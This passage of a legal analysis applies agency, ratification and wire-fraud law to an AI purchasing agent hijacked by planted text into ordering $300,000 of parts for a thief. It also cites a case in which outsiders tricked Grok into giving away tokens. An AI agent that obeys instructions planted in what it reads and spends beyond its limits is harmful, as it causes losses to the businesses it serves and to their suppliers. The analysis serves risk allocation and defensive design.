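Quill would then want Northfield to reimburse it. A principal must cover its agent's authorized expenses, but Northfield had not authorized this purchase. Harbor could also try to hold Northfield liable as an undisclosed principal. Northfield couldn't rely on its secret $50,000 limit, but it could still argue that no supplier would reasonably have thought this order was authorized.

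If Quill was a reseller, Northfield has no contract with Harbor. Quill takes Northfield's place in the original dispute and can argue that Harbor should have recognized the mistake. Northfield owes Quill nothing for parts it didn't order and never received.

Quill therefore bears the loss in most versions, but only if it can pay. If Quill is insolvent and Northfield isn't bound, Harbor is left with its $168,000 loss.

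### Limits passed down the chain

Whether the $50,000 limit on Northfield's agent binds Quill depends partly on whether the agent told Quill about it. Suppose Northfield's agent asked for parts without giving a budget, and Quill bought $60,000 of the right parts for the right address. If the software counts as an agent, it had no actual authority to approve more than $50,000. If it is a tool, its message was Northfield's own statement, and Quill could reasonably have understood that statement to permit the purchase. Northfield should therefore put the limit in the request.

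Telling Quill about the limit helps Northfield in a claim against Quill, but helps against Harbor only if Harbor also knows about it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a cryptographic chain of authority, which could give Harbor that information.

#### Narrower permissions at each step

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an agent should pass on only the permissions needed for the task it hands over. It also suggests separate rules about which permissions an agent may give to others, because an agent that can do a job may not be able to judge who else can do it safely. If Northfield had let its agent buy parts but not pass on the power to buy, Quill's agent could only have returned a list.

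*Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats each delegation as a contractual relation that software checks while the agents are working. It adds conditions, such as allowing an agent to act only in the European Union. Software can easily tell that $40,000 is less than $50,000, but deciding whether "urgent replacement parts" is narrower than "parts for the plant" is harder. The paper leaves a general method for such comparisons to each field.

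Blycha and colleagues would record the principal's consent in a machine-readable mandate before any delegation. The mandate would specify whether an agent may delegate, how many sub-agents it may create and how long the chain may be. Each sub-agent's credential would derive from that of the agent above it and could not grant more authority, and revoking the top credential would cancel all those below it. This fits the legal rule on consent well, but it works only if delegations pass through a system that enforces the mandate.

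Narrowing each agent's permissions still doesn't control the agents' total spending. If Northfield's agent hired six sourcing agents and gave each a $50,000 limit, they could spend $300,000 without any of them exceeding its authority. Blycha and colleagues therefore add a ceiling for the whole group.

#### Responsibility passed up the chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts. If company A hires B, B hires C, and C's failure causes A a loss, A claims from B, even if only C was at fault, and B claims from C. To make this workable, B's agent would check C's work and send A a signed report. But a signature shows only who issued the report, and an agent deceived by a catalogue page may mistakenly report that it completed the task.

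This arrangement is close to the existing rule that an appointing agent is responsible for its subagent. It mainly helps the company at the top of the chain. Harbor is not a party to the contract between Northfield and Quill, so it still has to rely on agency law or a claim of its own.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At set points, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The agent is software and can't pay damages, so its deployer would have to accept the liability. In Quill's case, a firebreak triggered by any order above the requested $40,000 would probably have prevented the loss if ordinary software had enforced it.

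*RAILS* (2026) suggests that each agent carry a record of its own performance and its delegation choices, including whom it hired and on what terms. A bad record wouldn't compensate Harbor, but the record could help prove who appointed Quill and what Quill was supposed to do.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) would make an agent's provider primarily responsible for actions outside the agent's permitted scope. The account holder would be responsible mainly for deliberate misuse or knowingly overriding warnings. Under that rule, Quill would bear the loss, and Northfield might escape liability even if it had been careless in letting its software hire anyone. That seems too generous to Northfield, which could have limited its agent to approved companies.

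### Signs that a chain of authority has broken

A lawyer can find most breaks by comparing the messages at each step with the permission behind them. The following signs deserve particular attention:

- **No permission to delegate.** Northfield's settings and contracts let its agent buy parts but contain nothing, express or implied, about hiring another company.
- **Authority that grows along the way.** The request to Quill is for $40,000, and the order that Quill sends is for $300,000.
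- **New details from outside the chain.** The thief's address appears in Quill's order but not in Northfield's request, which suggests that it came from something Quill's agent read.
- **An expired appointment.** Quill's agent places the order after its task has ended or after Quill has received notice that Northfield revoked its authority.
- **A link that rests on the agent's own word.** Harbor's only evidence that Quill represented Northfield is a message from Quill.
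- **A different buyer on the invoice.** Quill says it was only Northfield's agent, but it ordered in its own name and charged Northfield a markup.
- **A gap in the logs.** Nobody can show which company's agent introduced the false order. Gabison and Xian note that when courts can't separate the causes of a harm, they may hold each responsible party liable for all of it.

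## Check whether the company ratified the deal afterwards

Harbor has a slightly weaker case than Northfield on apparent authority, but Northfield still owes Harbor the $300,000 price if it ratified the order, meaning that it learned of the order and then accepted it.

### What a company can ratify, and how

Under section 4.01 of the *Restatement*, a company can ratify a deal in words or by conduct that reasonably implies consent. DeMott notes that ratification can take effect in US, English and French law even if neither the agent nor the third party hears of it. Harbor could therefore rely on an email in which one Northfield manager told another that the order was fine.

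Section 4.03 covers only acts by someone who acted as the company's agent or claimed to. In *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), a man sued three payday lenders over an unlawful advertising text sent by AC Referral, a marketing firm linked to them only through a chain of contracts. The Ninth Circuit held that the lenders could not have ratified the text, because AC Referral had never claimed to act for them and had not heard of them.

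Northfield's agent ordered in Northfield's name, so Harbor seems to meet this requirement easily. But ratification concerns an act "done by another". If the software is only a tool, the order was Northfield's own act and there is nothing to ratify. The court would then ask whether Northfield, once it knew of the mistake, went ahead with a contract it could have avoided, and would look at much the same evidence as it would for ratification. A court that applies agency law by analogy should apply the rules on ratification too. Otherwise Northfield could argue that its agent lacked authority, but Harbor could not give the usual reply that Northfield ratified the order.

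A thief who logs in with stolen credentials also claims to act for Northfield, so in the US Northfield could ratify his order. English and Singapore law may not allow this. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* cites *Brook v. Hook* (1871) for the rule that a forgery has no legal effect and nobody can ratify it. Courts would still have to decide whether using a stolen password amounts to forging a signature.

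English law also requires the agent to have acted openly for a principal. The leading case is *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant* (1901). According to Chest of Books' *Story Case*, a corn merchant named Roberts had authority to buy wheat for himself and Keighley jointly at a certain price. He paid more and bought in his own name, while privately intending to share the wheat. Keighley approved the purchase the next day but later refused delivery. The House of Lords held that Keighley could not ratify the purchase and so was not liable. Lord Shand objected to making a contract depend on "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor".

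An AI agent's log might record whom it was buying for, which would ease Lord Shand's problem of proof. But the log probably wouldn't satisfy the English rule, because the seller still wouldn't have known that it was dealing with an agent. The 2006 *Restatement*, by contrast, lets an undisclosed principal ratify. If Quill, the sourcing company, had overspent in its own name while secretly buying for Northfield, Northfield could ratify the purchase in the US but not in England.

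### Knowledge, partial acceptance and time limits

A company must know the material facts before it can ratify a deal. *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction on Justia, cites authority applying this rule to both express and implied ratification. But a company that knows it lacks information and approves the deal anyway takes the risk. Ikuta borrows an example from the *Restatement* in which an agent buys a chandelier without authority. The principal knows the chandelier came out of an old building but approves the purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier needs expensive rewiring, the principal bears the cost.

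A company that ratified a deal while honestly unaware of some material facts may be able to rescind the ratification, as *Section 2314* of the Civil Code allows in California. Page, in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, is less sure that the company can do so against a third party who has already acted on the ratification in good faith.

The company also has to ratify the whole deal or none of it, because the other side never agreed to only part of it. According to DeMott, a company that ratifies a deal also takes responsibility for any false statements used to win it. If a purchasing agent got a discount by inventing a rival offer, a company that ratifies the purchase becomes responsible for the lie.

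Ratification usually also waives the principal's claims against the agent. Northfield gives up nothing if the agent is its own software, but it could lose its claim against Quill. DeMott describes a US exception for a principal that ratified only to avoid a loss.

DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. Northfield could wait to see whether the price of parts rises, then accept the order only if it has become a bargain. Several rules limit this advantage:

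- In the US, under section 4.05, Harbor can withdraw before Northfield ratifies. Northfield also loses the power to ratify if changed circumstances would make ratification unfair to Harbor.
- In England, *Bolton Partners v. Lambert* (1889) lets Northfield ratify even after Harbor has withdrawn, but it must do so within a reasonable time.
- In Germany, Harbor can demand an answer, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal.

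If Harbor can't prove that Northfield ratified the deal, it can still rely on section 4.08. A court may stop Northfield from denying ratification if Northfield gave the impression that it had ratified, and Harbor reasonably relied on that impression and was worse off as a result.

### Automatic acts and unread logs

The stronger argument is that an automatic acknowledgment does not ratify an order. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction requires a "conscious and affirmative decision", and nobody makes one when software replies to software. If the agent lacked authority to place a $300,000 order, it also lacked authority to approve that order a second later. Harbor could argue that the acknowledgment is ratification because Northfield chose to send such messages and suppliers reasonably take them as confirmation. The acknowledgment might also support a claim under section 4.08, but only if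 Harbor shipped because of it rather than because of the order.

A scheduled payment doesn't ratify a deal either if nobody at the company knows about the deal. *What Amounts To Ratification*, another section of Page's treatise, describes an unauthorized promise to pay an employee's rent as well as his wages. The company didn't ratify the promise by paying the wages, because it didn't know about the promise to pay rent. Once a manager notices an unexplained $300,000 payment, though, Northfield has a reason to investigate.

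DeMott explains that consent must be specific, so a company doesn't ratify a particular order just by continuing to use its AI agent. Continued use may, however, show that the company accepts a practice. In *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), a student-loan guarantor's audits had found that debt collectors were calling numbers without the borrowers' consent. The guarantor recommended corrections but didn't object when its contractor kept using the same collectors, and it continued to receive the loan payments. Two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that a jury could find ratification, based on either actual knowledge or "willful ignorance". Judge Jay Bybee dissented because he found no evidence that the guarantor knew of or approved the particular unlawful practice. He thought the majority was really imposing strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault.

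The majority's reasoning would weaken the position of a deployer that knows its agent often exceeds its limit and keeps accepting the goods. But Northfield didn't necessarily know about an order just because its agent logged it. A court could impute the agent's knowledge to Northfield, but then Northfield would "know" of every unauthorized order immediately, and its silence could ratify orders that no person had seen.

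Harbor could reply that companies shouldn't benefit from ignoring their own logs. The Ninth Circuit cases suggest that an unread log should not be enough by itself to show ratification, but that an alert a manager saw and dismissed might be. In *Henderson*, the guarantor had audit findings that pointed to a problem. In *Kristensen*, the marketing company that had hired AC Referral knew only that AC Referral sent advertising texts, which was common and gave no reason to investigate.

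Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) says that customers have arguably adopted a transaction if they had a chance to correct an AI agent's error and chose not to. This is persuasive if a person looked at the order on a review screen. It is less persuasive if nobody opened the screen, because the company could have found the error but did not know about it.

### The Northfield order, day by day

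Suppose Harbor ships the parts on day 2 and the thief collects them on day 4. Police recover one fifth of the parts and deliver them to Northfield on day 8.

On day 1, Northfield's system automatically acknowledges Harbor's acceptance. Northfield has not ratified the order, because nobody there knows it exists. Northfield should have set the system to hold any order above $50,000 until a person approved it.

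On day 3, a clerk enters Harbor's $300,000 invoice, but Northfield still hasn't ratified the deal. The entry records only Harbor's request for payment, and a clerk is unlikely to have the power to approve such a large purchase. Harbor would argue that the amount alone gave Northfield reason to investigate. That argument would be much stronger if a purchasing manager who knew about the limit had approved the invoice without asking questions. The clerk should have sent the invoice to that manager. A call to Harbor that day might have saved the parts, because the thief had not yet collected them.

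On day 5, a manager reads the log and finds the order. Northfield has not ratified the order just by discovering it, but its silence from then on can be evidence of ratification. In *CompoSecure v. CardUX* (2018), the Delaware Supreme Court applied New Jersey law to a sales agreement that CompoSecure had signed without the required internal approvals. The court saw no error in a finding that CompoSecure had ratified the agreement by treating it as valid, taking its benefits and not rejecting it for six months. It sent the case back because a clause in CompoSecure's company agreement might have made the contract void, and a void contract cannot be ratified.

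In the New Jersey cases the court cited, silence counts as acceptance when a person who did not consent would naturally speak up, especially if that person knows exactly what the agent did. Silence is riskier if the other side is relying on the deal. Estates Gazette's *Worboys v Carter and another* describes an English farm tenant who never really wanted to transfer his tenancy but let the intended buyer believe it would go ahead. The buyer sold his own farm, and the trial judge ruled for the buyer.

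Northfield should write to Harbor on day 5 to reject the order, explain the hijacking and promise to return any parts that turn up. It should also stop the payment and suspend the agent. The thief already has the parts, so a short delay may not increase Harbor's loss, unless an earlier warning would have helped the police recover them.

**On day 9**, Northfield uses the recovered parts in its factory, knowing where they came from. Unless it has already rejected the order, Northfield has probably ratified the order and owes the full $300,000. Without a contract the parts belong to Harbor, so the natural explanation for using them is that Northfield accepted the purchase.

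A company may ratify a deal even after protesting against it. In *Majeed v. Weiss*, a case in Sri Lanka's *New Law Reports*, a buyer rejected a purchase that its agent had made without authority, but the seller insisted on the contract. The agent then took delivery of some of the goods and shipped them to the buyer, who dealt with them and accounted to the seller at the contract price. The court held that the buyer had ratified the purchase.

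If Northfield had rejected the order in writing on day 5, it would have a better argument than the buyer in *Majeed*, because it hasn't accounted for anything at the contract price. It could also cite the New Jersey rule that taking a benefit is only evidence of consent, and offer to pay for the parts it used. A court might prefer that to charging Northfield $300,000 for using $60,000 of parts. But Northfield would risk losing $240,000 over parts it could have bought elsewhere.

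Northfield would not ratify the order by storing the parts while protesting, because it could be holding them for Harbor. Northfield should return them or buy them under a new written contract. If it buys them at the order price of $60,000, it loses nothing, and Harbor's loss falls from $168,000 to $150,000.

### The returned tokens in the Grok and Bankr case

The return of about 80% of the tokens is poor evidence that anyone ratified the transfer, because returning a payment reverses it. DeMott discusses a similar argument from *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. A lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court held that this was not clear without further investigation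 of the facts.

xAI's position is stronger than the client's, since BeInCrypto reports that the money went back to Bankr, not to xAI. Bankr says it doesn't hold the wallet's funds, so on its own account it had no right to approve giving them away. Nothing public shows that the DRB community owned the tokens or that Grok had acted as its agent. Even if someone with authority over the tokens agreed that the attacker could keep the remaining 20% as a bounty, that would be a later settlement. It would not ratify the original transfer, because nobody can ratify just one fifth of it.

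### Why ratification matters more for bad deals than for thefts

A company that discovers a theft rarely wants to approve it and usually has no goods to keep. Northfield could ratify the deal by accident only because some of the parts came back.

When an agent makes a bad purchase, the company's staff may start using the goods before anyone complains. Suppose Northfield's agent, without outside interference, orders $60,000 of parts at 20% above the market price for delivery to the usual address. A purchasing manager reads the invoice, sees that the order exceeded the limit, and sends the parts to the factory. If Northfield finds a cheaper supplier a month later, it can't then reject the purchase. Harbor can rely on ratification without proving that it reasonably believed the agent had authority when Harbor accepted the order.

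The news site Forkast reports a warning that companies could inadvertently ratify contracts their AI agents made outside intended limits, and so be bound by them. That risk is greatest for ordinary purchases like this one. Patel (2026) argues in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* that relying on ratification also leaves companies unsure whether an AI agent's transaction is binding until the principal accepts or rejects it. A US supplier that doubts an agent's authority can shorten the wait by asking the buyer to confirm the order and withdrawing if the buyer doesn't answer. The two companies can also agree in advance on a deadline for objecting to unexpected orders.

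## Divide a loss caused by a fraudster: the hacked-email and wire-fraud cases

If Harbor can't show apparent authority and Northfield hasn't ratified the order, Harbor has lost $168,000 and has no contract to sue on. It can still argue that Northfield's carelessness let the thief in. The nearest decided cases concern hacked email. A criminal breaks into a seller's email account, or imitates it, and tells a buyer to pay into a new bank account. The buyer pays, and the criminal empties the account. The seller then demands payment, and the buyer objects to paying twice.

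### Two disputes over vehicles

A federal court in Florida decided one of the earliest of these cases, *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment*, in 2015. Arrow had agreed to buy twelve trucks for $570,000. Hackers got into both companies' email accounts and sent Arrow "updated" payment instructions that named a different beneficiary and an out-of-state bank. The seller, unaware of the hack, sent the correct instructions again, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Arrow paid the hackers, and the seller kept its trucks. The court found that neither company had been negligent with its email, but that Arrow should have checked with the seller because it had received conflicting instructions. Arrow therefore bore the whole loss.

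The Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) was less favorable to the seller. Beau Townsend, an Ohio dealer, sold twenty Ford Explorers to Don Hinds, an Indiana dealer, for $736,225. A hacker had gained access to the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager weeks earlier. He diverted Don Hinds's messages to the deleted items folder and forwarded copies to himself. When Don Hinds offered a check, the hacker replied as the manager, asked for a wire transfer for "tax related" reasons, and gave the details of a logistics company's account in Texas. Don Hinds paid in three installments and collected the cars.

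The trial judge thought both dealers had been negligent, but ordered Don Hinds to pay again because the seller, Beau Townsend, had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit reversed and called for a trial on how responsible each dealer was. The hacker had got in through Beau Townsend's email, and Don Hinds had followed odd instructions without checking them. A few days later, a third dealer, Bill Estes Ford, received fake instructions for six Explorers. Its staff became suspicious and contacted Beau Townsend, whose manager said he had never sent the instructions.

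### The imposter rule

Both courts borrowed from the law of checks. Suppose a thief poses as a supplier, persuades a company to write the supplier a check, signs the supplier's name on the back and cashes it. Section 3-404 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales and payments that the states have enacted, treats that signature as valid if the bank pays in good faith, so the company that dealt with the impostor bears the loss. If the bank was careless too, the company can recover from it, but only "to the extent the failure to exercise ordinary care contributed to the loss" (quoted in Wernick's *Risk Allocation in Fraudulent Funds Transfers to Cybercriminals*, 2025).

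Section 3-406 has a similar rule for forged signatures. Someone whose carelessness substantially contributed to a forgery can't rely on the forgery against a person who paid the check in good faith. If both were careless, the section divides the loss between them according to how much each one's carelessness contributed to it.

In the email cases, judges have simplified these provisions into a test that puts the loss on the company in the best position to prevent the fraud. Under the statute, whoever dealt with the impostor bears the loss by default, subject to an adjustment for the other side's carelessness. Judges applying the simpler test don't start from that default and only compare which company could better have prevented the fraud.

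#### The objection that an email is not a check

Section 3-404 is part of Article 3 of the UCC, which covers negotiable instruments. These are transferable documents, such as checks, that order or promise payment of a fixed sum, so they don't include hacked emails.

A federal court in Georgia raised this objection in *Peeples v. Carolina Container* (2021), where a company that had bought assets sent a hacker the money it owed the seller. The court decided the case under the purchase agreement, which required the buyer to compensate the seller for losses from any breach, so the buyer had to cover the missing payment however careful it had been. AGG's *Business Email Compromise Fraud* notes that nobody had asked the court to apply the imposter rule. The court's comment that applying it would arguably stray into "judicial law-making" therefore doesn't bind other courts.

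The objection to the statute is a good one, but a court can reach much the same result without the statute. In *Prosper Florida, Inc. v. Spicy World of USA, Inc.* (2022), the Texas First Court of Appeals relied instead on a common-law principle from *Lickbarrow v. Mason* (England, 1787). Under that principle, when one of two innocent people must bear a loss caused by a third, it falls on the one who enabled the third person to cause it. The seller argued that the UCC requires a buyer to pay for goods it has accepted, whatever happens to the money. The court replied that the UCC's rules on sales don't address diverted payments, and that the UCC itself requires courts to fill such gaps with common law.

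*Prosper* is more useful than the check rules for Northfield and Harbor, because the old principle is not limited to money and could apply equally to diverted goods.

### When a telephone call protects the payer

In *Prosper*, Spicy World bought 6,000 pounds of black pepper for $16,950. Over about a month, emails from the account of the seller's manager gave payment details for three British banks. Spicy World's manager asked why an American company wanted its money offshore. He testified that he then phoned the seller's manager, whose voice he knew, and was told that payment should go to a bank in Britain. He didn't ask which bank. The seller's manager never testified, and the trial judge believed the buyer. The appeals court let the judgment stand, and the seller went unpaid.

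The seller's expert concluded from time stamps that someone in another time zone had written the fake emails. But he conceded that a VPN, a cheap service that disguises a sender's location, could have produced the same pattern. He also couldn't tell whether anyone had deleted emails from the seller's records. A company that wants to blame an outsider needs more reliable records of where messages came from and whether any were deleted.

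In *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Development* (2025), the payer had also spoken to someone by telephone, but a California appeals court still made it bear a loss of $475,000. A restaurant company had agreed to settle an injury claim with a check payable to the trust account of the claimant's lawyers. A week later, an email from an address slightly different from the lawyers' own requested a wire transfer instead. According to the law firm Proskauer, the restaurant's lawyers then talked to the other firm's supposed "Head of Finance", who was the impostor's accomplice. Legal Newsline, a news site, reports that the phone number in the email didn't work, and that the court thought the restaurant's lawyers could have looked up the other firm's real contact details on the state bar's website.

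A call is therefore good evidence of care only if the number comes from a source other than the suspicious message. *Thomas* also shows that the best-position test can differ from negligence. The trial judge had found neither side negligent, but the appeals court held that the side better placed to stop the fraud could still bear the loss.

In the Ohio Court of Appeals' *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners International USA Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork Inc* (2026), the buyer did not call the seller before paying. Ohio Valley had bought railroad materials from Yangtze, a Maryland company, for at least 17 years and had always paid by check. In December 2021, Yangtze's owner himself asked Ohio Valley to cancel a check and pay electronically. Emails from his address then gave the details of a New Mexico account in the name of "Lucille A. Tierney DBA Yangtze Railroad Materials." Ohio Valley wired $44,806.70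 to that account.

The trial judge blamed Yangtze, partly because several people had access to the owner's email. The appeals court reversed in April 2026 and revived Yangtze's claim for $40,000. It held that Ohio Valley should at least have phoned before paying a stranger in another state, even if poor email security had made the fraud possible.

The lawyer Brandon Abshier says *Yangtze* appears to be the first Ohio appellate decision on the question, and reads it as a strong sign that Ohio will adopt the best-position test. The court was more cautious, writing that adopting such a rule was "not a foregone conclusion". It didn't decide the point because Yangtze hadn't challenged the rule. Ohio Valley filed no brief on appeal, so the judges also had no argument from the losing side.

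In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a federal court in Virginia made the claimant bear the loss of a $63,000 settlement payment. Someone had tried by email to divert the money to an account in London. The claimant's lawyer discovered the attempt, deleted the email and told nobody. Two days later, the opposing law firm received a similar request from that lawyer's real email address and paid. The court held that a warning would have prevented the loss, and that the paying firm had taken ordinary care.

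### One loser or a shared loss

These decisions disagree on whether a court can divide the loss between the parties. The Sixth Circuit told the trial court to apportion the loss by comparative fault if it applied the check rules. But in the same opinion it also told the trial court to find which dealer was in the best position to prevent the fraud, which suggests that one dealer should bear the whole loss. The Texas court explicitly put the whole loss on the company "most at fault". The courts in *Arrow*, *Bile* and *Thomas* also left one side with the whole loss.

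*Beau Townsend* could have ended with the loss divided by percentages, but Troutman Pepper Locke reports that the parties settled. The Sixth Circuit also marked its opinion as not recommended for full publication, which limits its value as precedent. A lawyer who asks for a 60/40 split can cite the wording of sections 3-404 and 3-406 and the reasoning in *Beau Townsend*, but none of these cases ended with a judge dividing a loss.

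The burden of proof is also unsettled. The Texas court found no authority on which of two innocent companies has to prove that the other was more careless, and it didn't need to decide.

### Claims against the banks

A company that has paid a thief often tries to recover the money from a bank. Article 4A of the UCC governs wire transfers and most other electronic payments between businesses, and it mostly replaces general arguments about carelessness with fixed rules. Card networks and payment platforms have their own rules.

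#### The payer's own bank

Under sections 4A-202 to 4A-204, a bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer did not authorize. But if the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, such as a code or a callback, a payment order that passes it can bind the customer even though a thief sent it. The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure, acted in good faith and respected any written limits the customer had set.

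The exception in section 4A-203 depends on where the thief got in. The customer escapes the loss if it can prove that the order did not come from:

- someone it had entrusted with payments or with the security procedure;
- someone who had gained access to its payment equipment, or had obtained the codes from a source it controlled.

If a criminal steals the codes, the loss falls on the party whose computers he stole them from, whether bank or customer, regardless of how careful either was. When the bank has to pay, section 4A-204 requires a refund with interest. A customer that is slow to report the problem can lose the interest but keeps the right to the refund, as long as it objects within a year.

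Banks sometimes lose because their own conduct was poor. Troutman Pepper Locke describes *Experi-Metal v. Comerica Bank* (2011), in which an Experi-Metal employee typed the company's login details into a fake bank page. Thieves then made 93 transfers within six hours, totaling more than $5 million. The court ordered the bank to repay the company's losses because allowing such unusual overdrafts did not meet reasonable standards of fair dealing. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), an appeals court found the bank's procedures unreasonable, partly because its system had flagged the withdrawals as unusual and nobody had reviewed the reports.

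These sections rarely help the payer in a hacked-email case, because the payer itself ordered the transfer and the bank sent the money where the payer directed.

#### The bank that receives the money

The Fourth Circuit's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) concerned the bank that received the money. Fraudsters sent Studco, a New York metal fabricator, an email saying that its steel supplier, Olympic, had changed banks. Studco made four payments totaling $558,868.71 to an account at 1st Advantage, a credit union in Virginia. The payment orders named Olympic, but the account belonged to Lesa Taylor, a local customer whom the fraudsters had hired for what she apparently believed was a real estate job.

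The credit union's software flagged the mismatch between the name and the account each time, but it produced hundreds or thousands of warnings a day, and nobody read them. The trial judge considered this commercially unreasonable and awarded Studco its loss plus $591,568 in attorney fees, according to CU Times' *Appeals Court Rules 1st Advantage FCU Not Liable for Fraudulent ACH Transfers* (2025).

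The Fourth Circuit reversed. Under section 4A-207, the receiving institution may rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name and number belong to different people, and a warning nobody has read does not count as actual knowledge. Judge James Wynn agreed with the result but thought the evidence could support a finding that an employee did know. Spotts Fain's *Fourth Circuit* explains that some overseas transfers Taylor attempted had triggered a federal alert, and the credit union's compliance manager had then investigated her account. Studco, which had already paid Olympic a second time, said it would ask the full court to rehear the case.

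*Studco* gives Harbor weak support for arguing that it didn't "know" about the strange delivery address if only its software had seen it. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that US banks process more than 33 billion of these automated transfers a year, and that checking names by hand would bring the system to a halt. Section 4A-207 protects banks to keep that system running. No similar statute protects a supplier, and the best-position test covers what a company should have noticed as well as what it knew.

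#### If Northfield's agent had paid the thief directly

Suppose the hijacked agent had told Northfield's bank to wire $300,000 to the thief instead of ordering parts. The order would have passed the security procedure because the agent would have used its normal credentials. Northfield would then have to rely on the exception, and would probably fail, because the outsider would have caused the payment through software that Northfield had entrusted with payments, even though he never had the codes.

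A written limit would have helped far more. If Northfield had told its bank in writing to refuse any payment above $50,000 from the agent, and the bank had paid anyway, the bank couldn't rely on the security procedure to hold Northfield to the payment. Putting the same limit in the agent's instructions doesn't protect Northfield in this way.

### The review that began in 2026

These rules may change. According to the Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), a joint committee of the Commission and the American Law Institute will study, "on a fast track", who should bear losses from fraudulent checks and wire transfers under Articles 3, 4 and 4A. The committee may draft amendments or decide that new official comments are enough.

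The announcement doesn't mention AI agents or specify whether the committee will take up disputes between a buyer and a seller over hacked email. A uniform law also takes time, because the Commission must approve it by a vote of the states, with at least twenty in favor, and each legislature then decides whether to enact it. Meanwhile, courts will have to decide disputes under the existing text.

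### How well the cases fit a hijacked agent

The cases apply most directly when a hijacked agent pays a genuine debt to the wrong account. Suppose Northfield owes Harbor $40,000 for parts, and Northfield's agent reads a planted notice that Harbor has changed banks and pays the thief. A court could apply *Arrow* and *Yangtze* almost unchanged. Northfield would probably have to pay again, because it could have called Harbor to confirm the new bank details before accepting them.

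The actual Northfield order differs in several ways.

| | Typical hacked-email case | Northfield order |
|---|---|---|
| Company whose system the criminal exploited | The seller | Northfield, the buyer |
| Company that parted with something | The buyer, which sent money | Harbor, which sent parts |
| Warning sign | A new bank account | A new delivery address |
| Author of the false message | The criminal | Northfield's own software |
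| Underlying deal | A sale both sides wanted | An order nobody at Northfield wanted |

The cases in the first three rows help Northfield because Harbor, like Ohio Valley and Arrow, sent something valuable to an unfamiliar destination without checking. A new delivery address for $300,000 of goods is much the same warning sign as new bank details for a payment of that size.

It helps Harbor that Northfield's own agent wrote the message. In most of the email cases, a criminal wrote the messages, and the hacked company's only failing was weak security. Northfield chose what its agent could read and left it without a hard spending limit. A court could reasonably judge those business decisions more harshly than letting a password be stolen.

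#### Whether Harbor has a claim at all

The missing deal is a more serious problem for Harbor. In *Prosper* and *Bile*, the payer used the other side's carelessness as a defense against paying twice. Harbor would be using Northfield's carelessness to demand money from it, even though, on this assumption, the two companies have no contract. Vinson & Elkins' *Who's to Blame* describes a 2024 decision, *Benchellal v. Okonite*, that shows the difficulty. A federal court in Houston rejected a wire-fraud victim's attempt to recover the money from its counterparty in negligence, in contract and under Texas's version of section 3-406.

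*Beau Townsend* suggests another route through section 2.05 of the *Restatement*, the rule on carelessly causing someone to believe in an agent's authority. The Sixth Circuit turned to that rule rather than discussing apparent authority in the strict sense. Its example was *Luken v. Buckeye Parking* (1945), in which a Cincinnati parking company couldn't staff its lot one day and blocked the entrance with a log. A seventeen-year-old posed as the attendant, took a regular customer's keys and crashed her car. The *Luken* court held that a jury could find the company liable if she had reasonably relied on appearances.

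Section 2.05 protects only a third party whose reliance was justified. If a court has already found that Harbor had no good reason to believe the agent had authority, it might reject this claim on the same ground. The Sixth Circuit suggested a milder approach, in which the buyer's carelessness would reduce the seller's liability but not eliminate it. That suggestion is the best support for letting Harbor recover part of its loss. But the court noted that later Ohio cases seem to require more than carelessness, and it left open whether *Luken* still applies to ordinary commercial disputes.

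According to a footnote in *Prosper*, the Texas principle mainly applies to someone who trusted the wrongdoer, or trusted an intermediary whose acts or negligence let the wrongdoer in. Northfield never trusted the outsider but did trust its purchasing agent, so Harbor would have to persuade the court that software can count as an intermediary.

#### What counts as a check between two agents

All these decisions assume that a person reads a message, becomes suspicious and picks up the phone. At Harbor, only software read the order before accepting it. So a court should ask how Harbor had set up the agent, for example whether orders to new addresses went to staff, and what Harbor's people did before the parts left the warehouse.

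A confirmation from Northfield's hijacked agent would have been little more reliable than the call in *Thomas*. Harbor needed to reach a person using contact details it already had on file.

Bankr's position is worse than Harbor's because, according to its founder, Bankr already knew that outsiders could trick Grok. In *Bile*, knowledge of an earlier attempt was enough to shift the whole loss.

### The Northfield loss, lapse by lapse

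If a court overcomes these difficulties, finds that the order doesn't bind Northfield, and divides Harbor's $168,000 loss by comparative fault, Harbor would probably bear the larger share. Courts have usually blamed the company that didn't call to confirm. If Harbor's share is 60%, it bears $100,800 and recovers $67,200 from Northfield.

The next table builds up to that result by adding one lapse with each row. The third row corresponds to the Northfield order. The percentages are illustrations, since courts have no fixed scale.

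| Lapse added | Northfield's share | Harbor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield leaves its only spending limit where planted text can override it | 100%: $168,000 | 0%: $0 |
| Harbor's agent accepts a new address without comparing it with earlier ones | 70%: $117,600 | 30%: $50,400 |
| Harbor ships on credit without calling Northfield | 40%: $67,200 | 60%: $100,800 |
| Northfield had caught a similar attack two days earlier and warned nobody | 60%: $100,800 | 40%: $67,200 |
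| An employee at Harbor saw an alert about the address and dismissed it | 45%: $75,600 | 55%: $92,400 |

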